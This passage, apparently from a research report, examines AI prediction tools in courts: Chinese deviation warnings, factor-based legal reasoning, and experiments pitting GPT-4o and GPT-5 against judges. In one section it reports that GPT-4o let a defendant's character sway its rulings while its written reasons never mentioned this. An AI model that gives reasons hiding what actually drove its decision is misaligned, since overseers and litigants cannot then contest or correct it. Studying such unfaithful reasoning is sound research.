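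Bex and Prakken feared that outcome predictors would make judges intellectually lazy. The American studies and the one-third figure from Malaysia count against the crudest version of this fear, in which judges approve whatever the program recommends.

The tool may still make judges lazy in a subtler way, because it saves time they would have spent reading earlier cases. Those cases explain why one offender received six months and another twelve, and a judge can use the reasons to decide which case the present one resembles. A recommended sentence omits those reasons. Override rates would not reveal this kind of laziness, because judges could read fewer cases and still often depart from the recommendation. Saving time is valuable, particularly where courts are overloaded, but a tool that retrieved the most similar cases could save some of that time without hiding the reasons.

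Bex and Prakken's other fear, of pressure on judges, is harder to assess from this research, because the studies mainly measure how judges respond to advice, and pressure depends on who notices when they reject it. In Kota Kinabalu, Chief Judge Wong, whose courts had launched the tool, was in the courtroom when the magistrate first used it. The magistrate still departed from the recommendation in one of the two cases. Ismail, the defence lawyer, thought that the tool "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates might accept its sentences without question. He was arguing for his clients and offered no figures, but his concern fits the way courts are organised, since junior magistrates have more to lose than experienced judges if their sentences seem unusual.

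The courts' two promises about the tool are also in tension. Wong promised consistent sentences, while the Chief Justice says that judges are not bound. If judges follow the recommendation in only a third of cases, it can make sentencing much more consistent only by drawing the other sentences closer to it, which would be anchoring. The obvious next step for a court leadership that wanted more consistency would be to ask judges to explain their departures. That would make the recommendation the normal decision, which Bex and Prakken argue a prediction cannot be.

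## Deviation warnings in Chinese courts and the independence of judges

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a judge's draft with the results of similar cases and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. This is the closest real example of checking a draft against a machine's prediction. In several courts the alarm also goes to the judge's superiors, so the practice raises questions about judicial independence as well as about the software.

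### What the warnings replaced

Many judgments in Chinese courts used to have no force until a court leader signed them. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, describes how front-line judges reported difficult cases up a hierarchy to these leaders, who were the court's president, vice-presidents and division heads. This secretive system encouraged corruption and unlawful interference. Reforms launched after 2014 took away the leaders' power to sign off on cases they had not heard, and gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their decisions.

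The Supreme People's Court then worried that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently, as had already happened in some courts that stopped requiring approval early. According to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019), the Supreme People's Court chose "similar judgments for similar cases" as the new way to supervise judges. Judges have to search for similar cases before they rule. If a ruling would conflict with an earlier one by the same court or a higher court, the court president and the division head should step in.

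The official aim is to treat like cases alike. China Justice Observer's *Why China Establishes Guiding Case System and Similar Case Retrieval System?* (2020) states more bluntly that the search system exists to "unify the application of law and restrict the discretion of judges". Courts also want to prevent corruption and local interference, and a digital record of every step makes it harder to influence a case secretly.

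Workload matters too. Jia Yu, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, writes in *论数字法院* ("On the Digital Court", 2024) that Chinese courts received about 13 million cases in 2012 and 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges barely grew. He argues that appeals and spot checks can no longer catch enough mistakes.

### How the software finds a deviation

The program extracts facts from the case file, such as the offence, the sum stolen and any confession. It finds earlier cases with similar facts, or uses a model trained on them, to work out the usual result. It then compares the draft with that result.

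*人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making") describes a research prototype of deviation warnings for sentencing. Its developers trained a neural network on 460,486 records from China's public judgments website, used it to predict sentences, and devised a measure to pick out the cases that deviated. Legal experts checked whether the program had flagged two of those cases correctly, but two cases are too few to establish how often it is right.

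The rule behind such an alarm can be very simple. Let D be the sentence in the draft, P the predicted sentence and T the margin the court allows. The program raises an alarm if

|D − P| > T

If the program predicts 15 months and the margin is four months, a draft sentence of 18 months passes and one of 20 raises an alarm. Someone has to choose that margin, and if the statute allows any sentence up to three years, it gives no basis for treating 18 months as normal and 20 as needing attention. Papagianneas's dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice?*, traces the reforms to a belief that automation will turn the administration of justice into a science. But choosing the margin means deciding how much discretion judges should have, and a better predictive model would not settle that.

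The choice of comparison cases also affects the result. Jiang and Sun (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律* ("Regional Differences in Judicial Justice"), point out that national guidance from 2020 limits the search to judgments of the Supreme People's Court and of courts in the judge's own province. The same draft judgment could therefore count as deviant in one province but not in another.

### Who receives the warning

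Fan (2024) reports in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge Under Observation") that by the end of 2021 the systems of 3,256 courts could send judges similar cases automatically. That figure does not show how many courts also issue deviation warnings, which researchers have documented in far fewer places. Luo (2026) gives the most direct account of these warnings in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, based on fieldwork and court documents. The table compares it with the other accounts.

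| Courts | What triggers the warning | Who receives it | What happens next | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some courts, by 2019 | A judgment differs greatly from those in similar cases, mainly in sentencing | The judge's superiors | The warning prompts them to start supervision | The Diplomat |
| Jiangxi province | A sensitive case, including one that may conflict with an earlier decision | Court leaders | They choose a supervisory measure, and the platform records it | Papagianneas |
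| Yibin, in Sichuan province | The same | Court leaders, sometimes in a higher court | They review the case, and the platform records even a failure to respond | Papagianneas |
| Shanghai | A possible error, a risk, or a departure from a standard | The judge and, for some risks, court leaders | The judge checks the case and responds | Jia |
| Courts in Luo's research | A draft differs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines | The judge | The judge must justify the difference to court leaders before going on | Luo |

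The Jiangxi and Yibin platforms mainly classify cases rather than check drafts. They often do this as soon as the court registers a case, and they flag the cases that leaders should watch. In Yibin the leaders may then read the file, attend the hearing, ask for a report and even replace the judge. If they disagree with the ruling, they may not change it themselves but must refer the case to a meeting of judges, which gives non-binding advice, or to the adjudication committee, the court's higher decision-making body.

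These descriptions need some caution. Papagianneas relied on the courts' reports on their own model projects, and says these cannot show how the platforms affect judges. Jia describes a programme he runs. Judges interviewed for the Diplomat article had used similar-case systems and complained that the cases they found were not similar enough to help. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) also found incomplete data and untested algorithms. They warn that such systems may weaken judges' authority, but they reject the simple picture of China as a model of digital authoritarianism. Luo's account is independent, but Luo does not say which courts make judges justify deviations, or how many judges have to.

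Many warnings in Shanghai's courts flag mistakes that a judge can confirm by looking at the records, and have little to do with predicting outcomes. By June 2024 the courts had built 1,390 models and embedded more than 320 in their case-handling system. Some check whether a party has died, or whether a civil court is about to award compensation that a criminal court has already ordered. These alerts pose no more threat to independence than a clerk who notices a wrong date. Other models compare a judge's use of discretion with past practice, for example in dangerous driving cases, and may flag a judge who has made no mistake.

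### The 2022 opinion and what followed

The Supreme People's Court set the national rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in courts in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 5 bars AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI results are only for reference, responsibility stays with the person who decides, and users may refuse AI help or stop using it at any time.

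Article 10 then directs courts to develop software that warns of deviations from the usual standards of judgment, and lists this under court management. The two articles are formally consistent, because a warning does not decide anything. But the right to refuse gives a judge little protection when the warning goes to the division head, who is then the user. Article 5 expressly allows results to serve as a reference for supervision as well as for judging.

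Article 6 provides for transparency mainly to the authorities that examine and register the systems. It does not give a defendant the right to know that a draft sentence triggered a warning. Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that words such as "transparency" and "fairness" hide differences between Chinese and common law courts, and Article 6 is a good example.

The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a South China Morning Post story that judges had to consult the system before passing sentence and explain in writing if they rejected its advice. This duty is stricter than anything in the opinion. The story is hard to reconcile with Article 5 if it describes the whole country, but it resembles what Luo found in some courts.

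The 2022 opinion was still the main guidance in August 2025, according to the University of Oxford's AI Justice Atlas, and China had no legislation specifically on artificial intelligence in criminal proceedings. Meanwhile, Fan (2025) writes in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("The Operation and Logic of Trial Management") that courts have since 2023 promoted a new form of review of judgments by court leaders and indicators of judicial quality. Fan thinks this conflicts with the earlier promise that those who hear cases would decide them.

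In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more work on digital courts. A later tender document from the Shanghai High People's Court, *上海“数字法院”（二期）* ("Shanghai 'Digital Court', Phase Two"), says the city's project began with warnings for supervision and will now also help judges handle cases.

### How a check becomes deference

The same warning can put very different pressure on a judge depending on who sees it. Suppose a judge drafts a sentence of 20 months for an assault because the defendant attacked the victim in front of her child. The program's input does not mention the child, and it predicts 15 months.

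If only the judge sees the warning and the system keeps no record, she can reread the file, find that her reason is sound and keep the 20-month sentence. Research on anchoring suggests that the number may still influence her, but nothing happens to her if she ignores the warning.

If the system logs the warning for her superiors, she has something to lose even if they never mention it. Fan compares her position to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard can see every cell but the prisoners can't see the guard. Court leaders can look up each judge's cases and how far they depart from set standards, while the judge can't tell whether anyone is looking. Appraisal results affect promotion and bonuses, and Fan argues that a judge who wants to do well has good reason to use less discretion and stay close to the formal standard.

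If a judge also has to explain the difference, departing from the prediction takes up her time. Jia reports that judges in the lowest courts closed an average of 274 cases each in 2022. If a fifth of a judge's drafts triggered a warning and each explanation took 45 minutes, she would spend about 41 hours a year on explanations, a full working week that she could avoid by always following the prediction. She also has to explain herself to people who can affect her career, and satisfy them before the case can continue.

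No one has ordered the judge to impose 15 months, but in a hard case she may do so partly to avoid the warning. The law permits both sentences, so she can give credible legal reasons for either, and the defendant may never learn that the warning affected her choice. The pressure is therefore strongest where judges have the most discretion, which is also where predictions tend to be least reliable.

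The court's records would not show that a judge had deferred to the prediction. Once judges learn what triggers an alarm, they can avoid it while drafting, and the system then records them as agreeing with the prediction. A fall in the number of alarms could therefore mean that judges have become more consistent or that they have stopped resisting. Luo reports that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. Judges in one Jiangsu court described a platform that drafts whole judgments as offering "multiple-choice justice".

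The margin can also narrow without any change to the rule. Suppose a court flags the harshest tenth of sentences and the most lenient tenth. If judges move those sentences towards the average, the next year's cutoffs will be closer to the average, and a sentence that was not flagged this year may be flagged then.

This argument is inferred from judges' incentives, and nobody has measured how often judges yield to the warnings. The nearest figures concern Shanghai's "206" system, which recommends sentences to both prosecutors and judges. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) found that judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors prepared with the system and 65.6% of those prepared without it. The software may have improved the recommendations, or judges may have been reluctant to reject a sentence that their own system would treat as normal. Wu and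 Lin suggest making judges form an initial view before they consult the system. That would reduce anchoring, but it would not help a judge who fears what her superiors will think if her sentence differs from the system's.

### Whether the warnings protect judges too

A defender of the Chinese system can point out that the previous one was worse. Leaders who could once withhold a signature now have to act through a platform that records each intervention. Papagianneas cites research finding that the reforms strengthened individual judges' autonomy, partly because leaders feared leaving a record. The Yibin platform monitors leaders as well as judges, and its rules forbid leaders to give oral instructions.

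This is a strong argument against returning to the old approval system but a weaker defence of the warnings, because the ban on secret interference and the duty to record it would work without them. According to surveys Papagianneas describes, some leaders also kept their interventions off the record, because their power over judges' careers discouraged judges from writing anything down. Software can also screen every draft, whereas a division head could never read them all closely. One provincial high court described the change to Luo as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

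The warnings can also enable political interference, which judicial independence exists to prevent. The Yibin platform flags sensitive cases, including disputes that may threaten social stability and some in which a government department is a party. Through the same channel that alerts them to an inconsistent sentence, leaders can learn that a judge is about to hear a claim against the local government. Papagianneas concludes that the platforms are meant to allow political intervention while curbing interference for private gain. Other countries may have no such aim, but a court that builds a system to monitor pending decisions has to trust everyone who will later control it.

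The case for monitoring judges is stronger when it concerns patterns across many cases. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"), studied nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The identity of the judge explained between 5% and 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges sentenced much as their colleagues did, and only a few departed significantly from that practice, some of them for several offences. Wu would leave the majority's discretion alone and concentrate on the outliers. A court could do this by auditing closed cases, as with the asylum judges, without issuing warnings on draft judgments.

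Corruption is harder to leave until after the judgment, because a bribed judge may free someone who should be in prison. Jia describes legal representatives whose clients received suspended sentences far more often than normal. The Shanghai system put them on a watch list and sent court leaders an instruction to review their cases closely within a set time. Such a high rate of suspended sentences is a good reason to investigate the representative, but it may also come from skill or a careful choice of clients. An honest defendant who hires that representative then faces extra scrutiny for reasons unrelated to the case. Investigators who look for payments would put much less pressure on the judge than a leader who reviews the draft judgment.

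### Appeal, precedent and colleagues' advice

Judges already face pressure to agree with each other. Appeal courts overturn their rulings, earlier decisions guide or bind them, and colleagues tell them that a sentence looks too high. A defender of deviation warnings may ask why a warning would undermine judicial independence if these pressures don't.

A deviation warning reaches the judge before she issues a judgment, whereas an appeal begins afterwards. On appeal, both sides can argue about the judgment, and a higher court that overturns it must explain what was wrong, usually in a document the parties can read. The original judgment also stays on record, so its reasoning may persuade another court later. If the judge gives way to a warning, she never issues the unusual decision, and neither the parties nor an appeal court can learn that she once thought it right.

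Appeals can still intimidate judges, especially where reversals count against them. The Jiangxi platform is meant to reduce this pressure by letting a first-instance judge reply when a higher court overturns a ruling. According to Papagianneas, the court admits in its own report that lower-court judges were reluctant to object and that higher-court judges disliked it when they did. A formal right to reply is therefore worth little if the person who receives the reply has power over the judge. The same is probably true of a judge's written explanation for an alarm.

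Precedents put pressure on judges through the reasoning they contain. A judge can compare the facts of an earlier case with those of the present one and explain in the judgment why a difference matters. Liu (2026), in *差异化判决的说理义务及其逻辑展开* ("The Reason-Giving Obligation of Differentiated Judgments"), argues that a justified departure from similar cases is part of treating like cases alike, and that judges who depart have a special duty to give reasons. The reasons may concern the facts, the values at stake or the interpretation of the law. This duty is reasonable, but it concerns the reasons a judge gives for the judgment, which weakens a possible defence of the warnings, that an alarm only enforces the duty. An explanation to a division head is private, so the parties cannot correct a mistake in it or use it on appeal.

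Similar-case searches come closer to precedent than a warning alone does, because they show the judge actual decisions with reasons. But Luo reports that authorities within the courts often decide what counts as similar. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers had no access to the "206" system and often didn't know that anyone was using it. Without seeing the comparison cases, a lawyer can't argue that the client's case is different.

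Advice from colleagues is usually private too, so an influence on a judge can be legitimate without being public. A colleague who thinks 20 months is too long can say why, hear about the child and change her mind. The judge can also ignore the advice. If the same advice comes from the person who decides the judge's promotion, it becomes pressure even when the reasons are good. The comparison with colleagues therefore gives much more support to a warning that only the judge sees than to one that goes to the judge's superiors.

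A court could redesign the check to meet most of these objections. The alert would name earlier decisions instead of giving a deviation score, and both parties could see it and comment on it. The judge would address any relevant decision in the judgment, and the court would have to keep alerts out of judges' performance appraisals. The software would then do roughly what a lawyer does when citing a precedent, and the court would no longer need the predicted outcome.

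The argument from independence is weakest when a judge privately compares a draft judgment with a prediction. Medvedeva and McBride would forbid that too, but the argument supports that ban only if private checks are unlikely to stay private. The Jiangxi platform gives some reason to think they are, since every user has an account and the system links each action to a named member of staff. A court that promised not to look at its judges' warnings could later decide to read the old ones, unless the software had never stored them.

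## Programs that give legal reasons, from factor models to language models

A forecast or deviation score on its own gives a judge no reasoning to assess. If a program gives a legal reason, she can compare it with the file and the law and reject it if it is wrong. Bex and Prakken therefore want judges to consider only a program's legal justification and to ignore its prediction and test record. When they wrote this in 2021, few programs could offer legal reasons. Language models now write them on request, so Bex and Prakken's view can be tested on programs that give reasons.

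### An argument built from factors

The best candidates in 2021 were the trade secret programs of Kevin Ashley and his students, two of which were 88% and 92% accurate. Each factor that people mark in a case favours one side. In an invented example of how factors and precedents produce an argument, a company claims that a competitor stole the design of its machine.

| | Factors for the company | Factors for the competitor | Winner |
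|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case A | Competitor signed a non-disclosure agreement | Public information revealed the design | Company |
| Earlier case B | Company took security measures | Public information revealed the design; company told outsiders | Competitor |
| New case | Competitor signed a non-disclosure agreement; company took security measures | Public information revealed the design | ? |

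The company cites case A. Every factor that helped the winner there is present again, and the competitor has no factor on its side that the loser in case A lacked. The company's position is therefore at least as strong as the one that won. If C stands for the factors that favour the company and D for those that favour the competitor, a precedent won by the company supports it in this way when

C(precedent) ⊆ C(new case) and D(new case) ⊆ D(precedent)

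where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The competitor cites case B, which went its way despite the security measures. The company can distinguish that case, because there it had told outsiders its secret and nobody had signed an agreement. A simple program could predict a win for whichever side has a precedent that the other side cannot distinguish, which here is the company.

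A judge can test each step of this argument. She may find that the agreement had expired, that a higher court has overruled case A, or that whoever marked the factors missed a disclosure. She could not learn any of this from the 92%, and if every step holds, the 92% adds nothing she could put in a judgment.

A program can mark cases for factors without producing such an argument. In 1974, Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard predicted Canadian tax cases with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the result of the earlier cases most like it. Bex and Prakken point out that such a program can show a judge similar cases, but that these alone are not a legal explanation. They have more hope for knowledge-based programs, which apply a model of legal reasoning and base their prediction on the resulting argument.

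### Why good predictions don't vouch for the reasons

A program can pick the right winner for a reason no court would accept, and accuracy on a test set measures only how often it picks the right winner. Bex and Prakken therefore want legal experts to rate the explanations, as doctors once rated the advice of MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. In Prakken's account, three senior experts rated the diagnoses and treatments given by eight experts and by MYCIN, and MYCIN did best. Volokh's panel of retired judges would work similarly, but it would rate how persuasive an opinion is.

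High ratings still would not show that the explanations help anyone. A judge might ignore a sound explanation or already know what it contains. Bex and Prakken also ask for trials with real users, like the old studies of Tessec, the Dutch system for administrative decisions. Another of their examples is CATO, a program that teaches law students to argue from factors. In a legal writing class, one group learned from CATO and another from a human instructor. Both groups took written exams before and after, and their scores improved equally.

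A program that passed both kinds of test could still give a bad explanation in the next case. Bex and Prakken compare this to a court choosing which law journals to provide for its judges. The court considers a journal's general quality, but a judge reading it still has to decide whether a particular article is right.

### A war crimes appeal

Language models take the documents in a case and write a decision with reasons, without needing anyone to mark factors for them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with professional judges by reusing an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students.

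The case was an appeal to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a military commander, had supplied an allied army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether this counted as aiding and abetting only if he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Participants received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling.

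Spamann and Klöhn varied the earlier ruling and the defendant's character. The ruling held either that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, or that the law required it, which favoured reversal. The defendant either showed remorse and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no obvious bearing on the legal question, although Posner and Saran concede that remorse might arguably be relevant to what he had intended.

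GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times, using summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent and defendant | GPT-4o | Federal judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction, sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
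| Supports conviction, unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Favours reversal, sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Favours reversal, unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal than when it supported the conviction. The defendant's character affected them, mostly when the precedent supported the conviction. But there were only 31 judges across four versions, so each percentage for them is based on a handful of people. GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character.

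Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o "applies precedent correctly". Their figures support a weaker claim, because the model still upheld the conviction in 76% of the runs where the precedent favoured reversal. This may not have been a mistake, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. But it could reflect a general tendency to side with the lower court, as Posner and Saran suspect.

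They also gave GPT-4o the same files and asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 18 in three versions and 17 in the fourth, although the real judges' rates ranged from 40% to 100%. The model's predictions hardly varied, even though its own decisions on the same files varied with the law. This supports Bex and Prakken's point that deciding a case and predicting its outcome are different tasks.

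Newer models forecast better, but their scores can be misleading. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models predict every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models got some aspects surprisingly right, but the usual measures overstated how well they did. *The Economist* built a similar program, SCOTUSbot, which also writes mock opinions. Smith reports in *No judicial drones* that it predicted Donald Trump would lose the 2024 case on presidential immunity by 7–2 or 9–0. The court had ruled largely in his favour. The forecast was badly wrong, but that does not show whether the program or the court read the precedents better.

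### A car accident

Few judges hear war crimes appeals, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with a routine dispute. They used an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In it, a passenger is seriously injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. She could recover the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

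In one version the court sits in Wyoming, where courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other it sits in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived when the accident happened. They also varied the location of the accident and which of the two people seemed more sympathetic.

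GPT-5 read the whole file and chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did the same. The judges chose it 52% of the time. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear, accurate and well written in every case. Companies have released stronger models since.

One way to test whether a program responds to the law is to change the legal rule and keep the facts the same. GPT-5's result changed as the rule required, and it stayed the same when only the people's characters changed. An older model, GPT-4.1, applied the law of the shared home state whatever the rule was, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. Its overall score of 50% does not distinguish this from guessing.

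The judges' 52% may understate how well they did. Of the 61 judges, 48 had the South Dakota version, and 22 of them chose the expected law, compared with 10 of the 13 who had the Wyoming version. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, so some of the 26 supposed errors may have been lawful uses of discretion. But 14 of those 26 judges wrote that the two people lived in different states, which became true only after the accident. That is a mistake on either reading of the standard. If the other 12 were right, the judges' score rises to 44 out of 61, or 72%. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, which somewhat favored the model in the comparison. Even so, GPT-5 was clearly more reliable than the judges on this kind of problem.

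Several of Bex and Prakken's objections to text-based predictors therefore do not apply to current language models, which can give reasons on the merits. A model that decides a case is also doing the judge's task, so it makes sense to compare the two when experimenters have fixed the right answer in advance. But the reference class argument still applies. A perfect record on eight versions of one accident does not give the probability that the model is right about a custody dispute, and a judge who accepts its answer because of that record is deferring to the model.

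### Whether following the law makes a better judge

Posner and Saran are reluctant to call the models better judges. Only 31% of the judges in the accident experiment applied the damages cap, although the expected law required it in 46% of their cases. The judges may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. Legal realists would see some value in this, because judges who depart from a harsh rule can spare people bad results and keep the public's trust.

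In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and that nobody would prefer students to experienced judges. This argument is weak because students are unfit to be judges for many reasons, and ignoring a defendant's charm when deciding what "aiding" means is not necessarily one of them.

The realist defence also fits badly with the demand for justification. A judge who thinks the cap unjust can say so and argue that the law leaves room to avoid it. Two judges in the Wyoming version did this by invoking a public policy exception. A judge who avoids the cap for the same reason but writes only about where the parties lived has not given the losing side a reason it can contest.

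### An examination in Poland and a trial in Pakistan

Researchers have begun to run the kinds of tests that Bex and Prakken asked for. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Experts, including judges, assessed the judgments the models wrote. On average the models got 72% of the facts right, but their legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate, and some cited provisions that don't exist.

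The most advanced of them, GPT-4.1, wrote documents that could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. This was the model that ignored Wyoming's rule in the accident experiment, so we can infer little about its successors from the exam. The exam does show why the raters have to be experts who read closely, because GPT-4.1's fluent style hid its poor reasoning.

The largest trial with real users took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 128,000 judgments and 943 statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 received the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without the assistant.

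Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% a year at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly, if at all. A GPT model rated the writing by comparing each judge's opinions from before and after the trial. Two Pakistani lawyers repeated some of these comparisons and agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0%.

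This is good evidence that a language model can help working judges. It does not show whether judges should read a model's reasons for a particular result, because the judges mainly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and support drafting. The training also steered them towards tasks such as improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Fewer appeals do not prove that the decisions were better, since litigants may appeal less because a judgment is right or because it is more convincingly written.

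### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In a knowledge-based program, the argument is the calculation that leads to the result. A language model writes both a result and an argument, and the argument may have little to do with how the model reached the result. Eric Posner described this problem in an April 2026 lecture as one of three obstacles to replacing judges. As reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he doubted that models' reasons "are the motivations for their actual decisions".

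His experiments with Saran give some support for this doubt. In the version of the war crimes appeal with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, they told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist. It still upheld the conviction every time, but now justified this by the realities of modern warfare. In another variation, they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. This time the defendant's character affected its answers, but it never mentioned this in its reasons.

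GPT-4o could also argue for either result. Posner and Saran gave it Lon Fuller's essay in which five fictional judges disagree about whether trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. They then asked how each judge would decide the war crimes appeal, and the model wrote two rationales for upholding the conviction, two for reversing it and one that reached no decision.

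Human judges give unfaithful reasons too. None of the 31 federal judges mentioned sympathy, although it evidently influenced them. Three of them gave reasons that supported the opposite decision, perhaps because they had only an hour. GPT-4o never did this. In one part of the accident experiment, where the expected law included the cap, GPT-4o wrongly chose the other state's law 21 times and mentioned the cap in seven of those opinions. Seventeen judges made the same choice, and none of them mentioned the cap.

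On Bex and Prakken's view, a judge who reads a model's reasons as advice need not worry much about this. If only the content of an argument counts, its author's hidden motives don't affect whether it is sound. But a judge who checks only the content of a draft can miss what it leaves out. If an asylum applicant's nationality led a model to favour refusal, every sentence in its draft might be correct while the best point in the applicant's favour is missing. A judge who knows the file may notice the omission, but one who relies on the draft to save time probably won't.

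Asking the model for the strongest argument on each side, without a conclusion, would be safer. A Lawfare article considers a related use, in which judges prepare for a hearing with the help of a language model. It put questions from a US appeal about TikTok to a model and found the answers impressive.

Unfaithful reasons do more harm if a program decides cases alone. People plan their affairs around the reasons given in earlier judgments. If something other than those reasons produced the judgments, the next decision may surprise people who relied on the stated reasons.

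### Weighing an argument or deferring to it

Bex and Prakken's comparison with law journals works well for the trade secret example, where the judge receives a short argument she can test, but less well for a draft judgment. Someone writing a journal article usually knows nothing of the case before the court, and both parties can find the article and answer it. A model's draft names the winner of the dispute and is in a form the judge could sign, and the parties may never see it.

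A judge would also find it hard to follow Bex and Prakken's advice to assess the explanation and ignore the prediction, because a reasoned draft contains its conclusion. If the draft awards €50,000, the research on anchoring suggests that the figure will influence her.

Many American judges already use these tools. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey in which the university's researchers contacted a random sample of 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. Of those who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% did so daily, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026). These figures do not show whether the tools influence decisions.

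On some questions, a judge can do little with a model's answer except defer to it. Posner mentioned in the lecture a federal appeal judge who asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this and found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds. How people ordinarily use a word is a fact, so the model's answer is closer to testimony than to legal argument, and its value depends on the model's reliability. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with ordinary people's and found at best a moderate correlation.

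An experiment could test whether judges weigh a model's legal arguments or defer to them. Researchers would give judges drafts written by a model, some sound and some with a planted flaw, such as a misread precedent. Judges who weigh the arguments should reject the flawed drafts much more often than the sound ones. If they adopted, say, 80% of the sound drafts and 75% of the flawed ones, they would be mostly deferring, even if they believed they had read the drafts carefully.

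### The case for machine judges, and what judges say

In November 2026 Zoe McCallum published an article entitled "I would rather be judged by a robot". According to the summary in Downes (2026), which has the same title, McCallum argues that the machine has a complete understanding of the law and that the time of day does not affect its judgment. McCallum also argues that models now invent far fewer facts and sources than they used to, and that humans are far more biased than models.

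The accident experiment supports part of this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied the expected law every time and did not favour the more sympathetic person. Whether models are free from bias is less certain, because some of those that Posner and Saran tested on the war crimes appeal responded to the defendant's character. Still, the judges' record in both experiments makes it hard to object to machines merely because they are imperfect.

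Downes replies that people sense countless variations in why others act as they do, even when they can't name or explain them. This ability may well help a judge understand a witness, but it is an awkward defence of human judging because a litigant cannot contest an influence that the judge cannot name. The sympathy in the war crimes appeal was apparently such an influence.

Judges themselves tend to be more open to software in minor cases than in serious ones. In a 2025 study, Erin Solovey, Brian Flanagan and Daniel Chen, who also proposed the choice monitor, interviewed twelve British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. Smith reports that the judges welcomed help with summaries and administrative work, and thought software might recommend sentences or even resolve some small claims by itself. One contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending someone to prison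 or taking their children into care. For decisions as serious as the last two, the judges wanted a human "as a matter of principle".

They gave several reasons. One said judges are appointed for their ability to see when logic leads to a wrong result, and to find a humane one. Others said a trial helps the losing side understand why it lost, which matters for settling disputes peacefully. They also feared that judges would come to rely on a model's output without reading the source documents. UK Supreme Court judges typically write their own judgments, and one insisted that nobody else would write any part of theirs.

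Twelve interviews can't show what most judges think, and the interviewees have an interest in their profession's future. The point about humane results is also less distinctive than it sounds, because a language model can argue that applying a rule literally would be cruel. The fear about source documents is better founded, since a judge who hasn't read the file can't tell what a draft leaves out. The appeal to principle does not depend on how good the models are. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, takes a similar position in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He accepts software that summarises large amounts of material but not software that judges cases.

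Posner ended up close to this view, at least for evenly balanced cases. The University of Chicago Law School reports that in his lecture he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. In such a case the law permits either outcome, and a good model can write a sound justification for each. Better reasons therefore cannot settle the case, and the remaining question is who should have the authority to decide it.

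## Court rules and rulings of 2024 to 2026 that reserve decisions to judges

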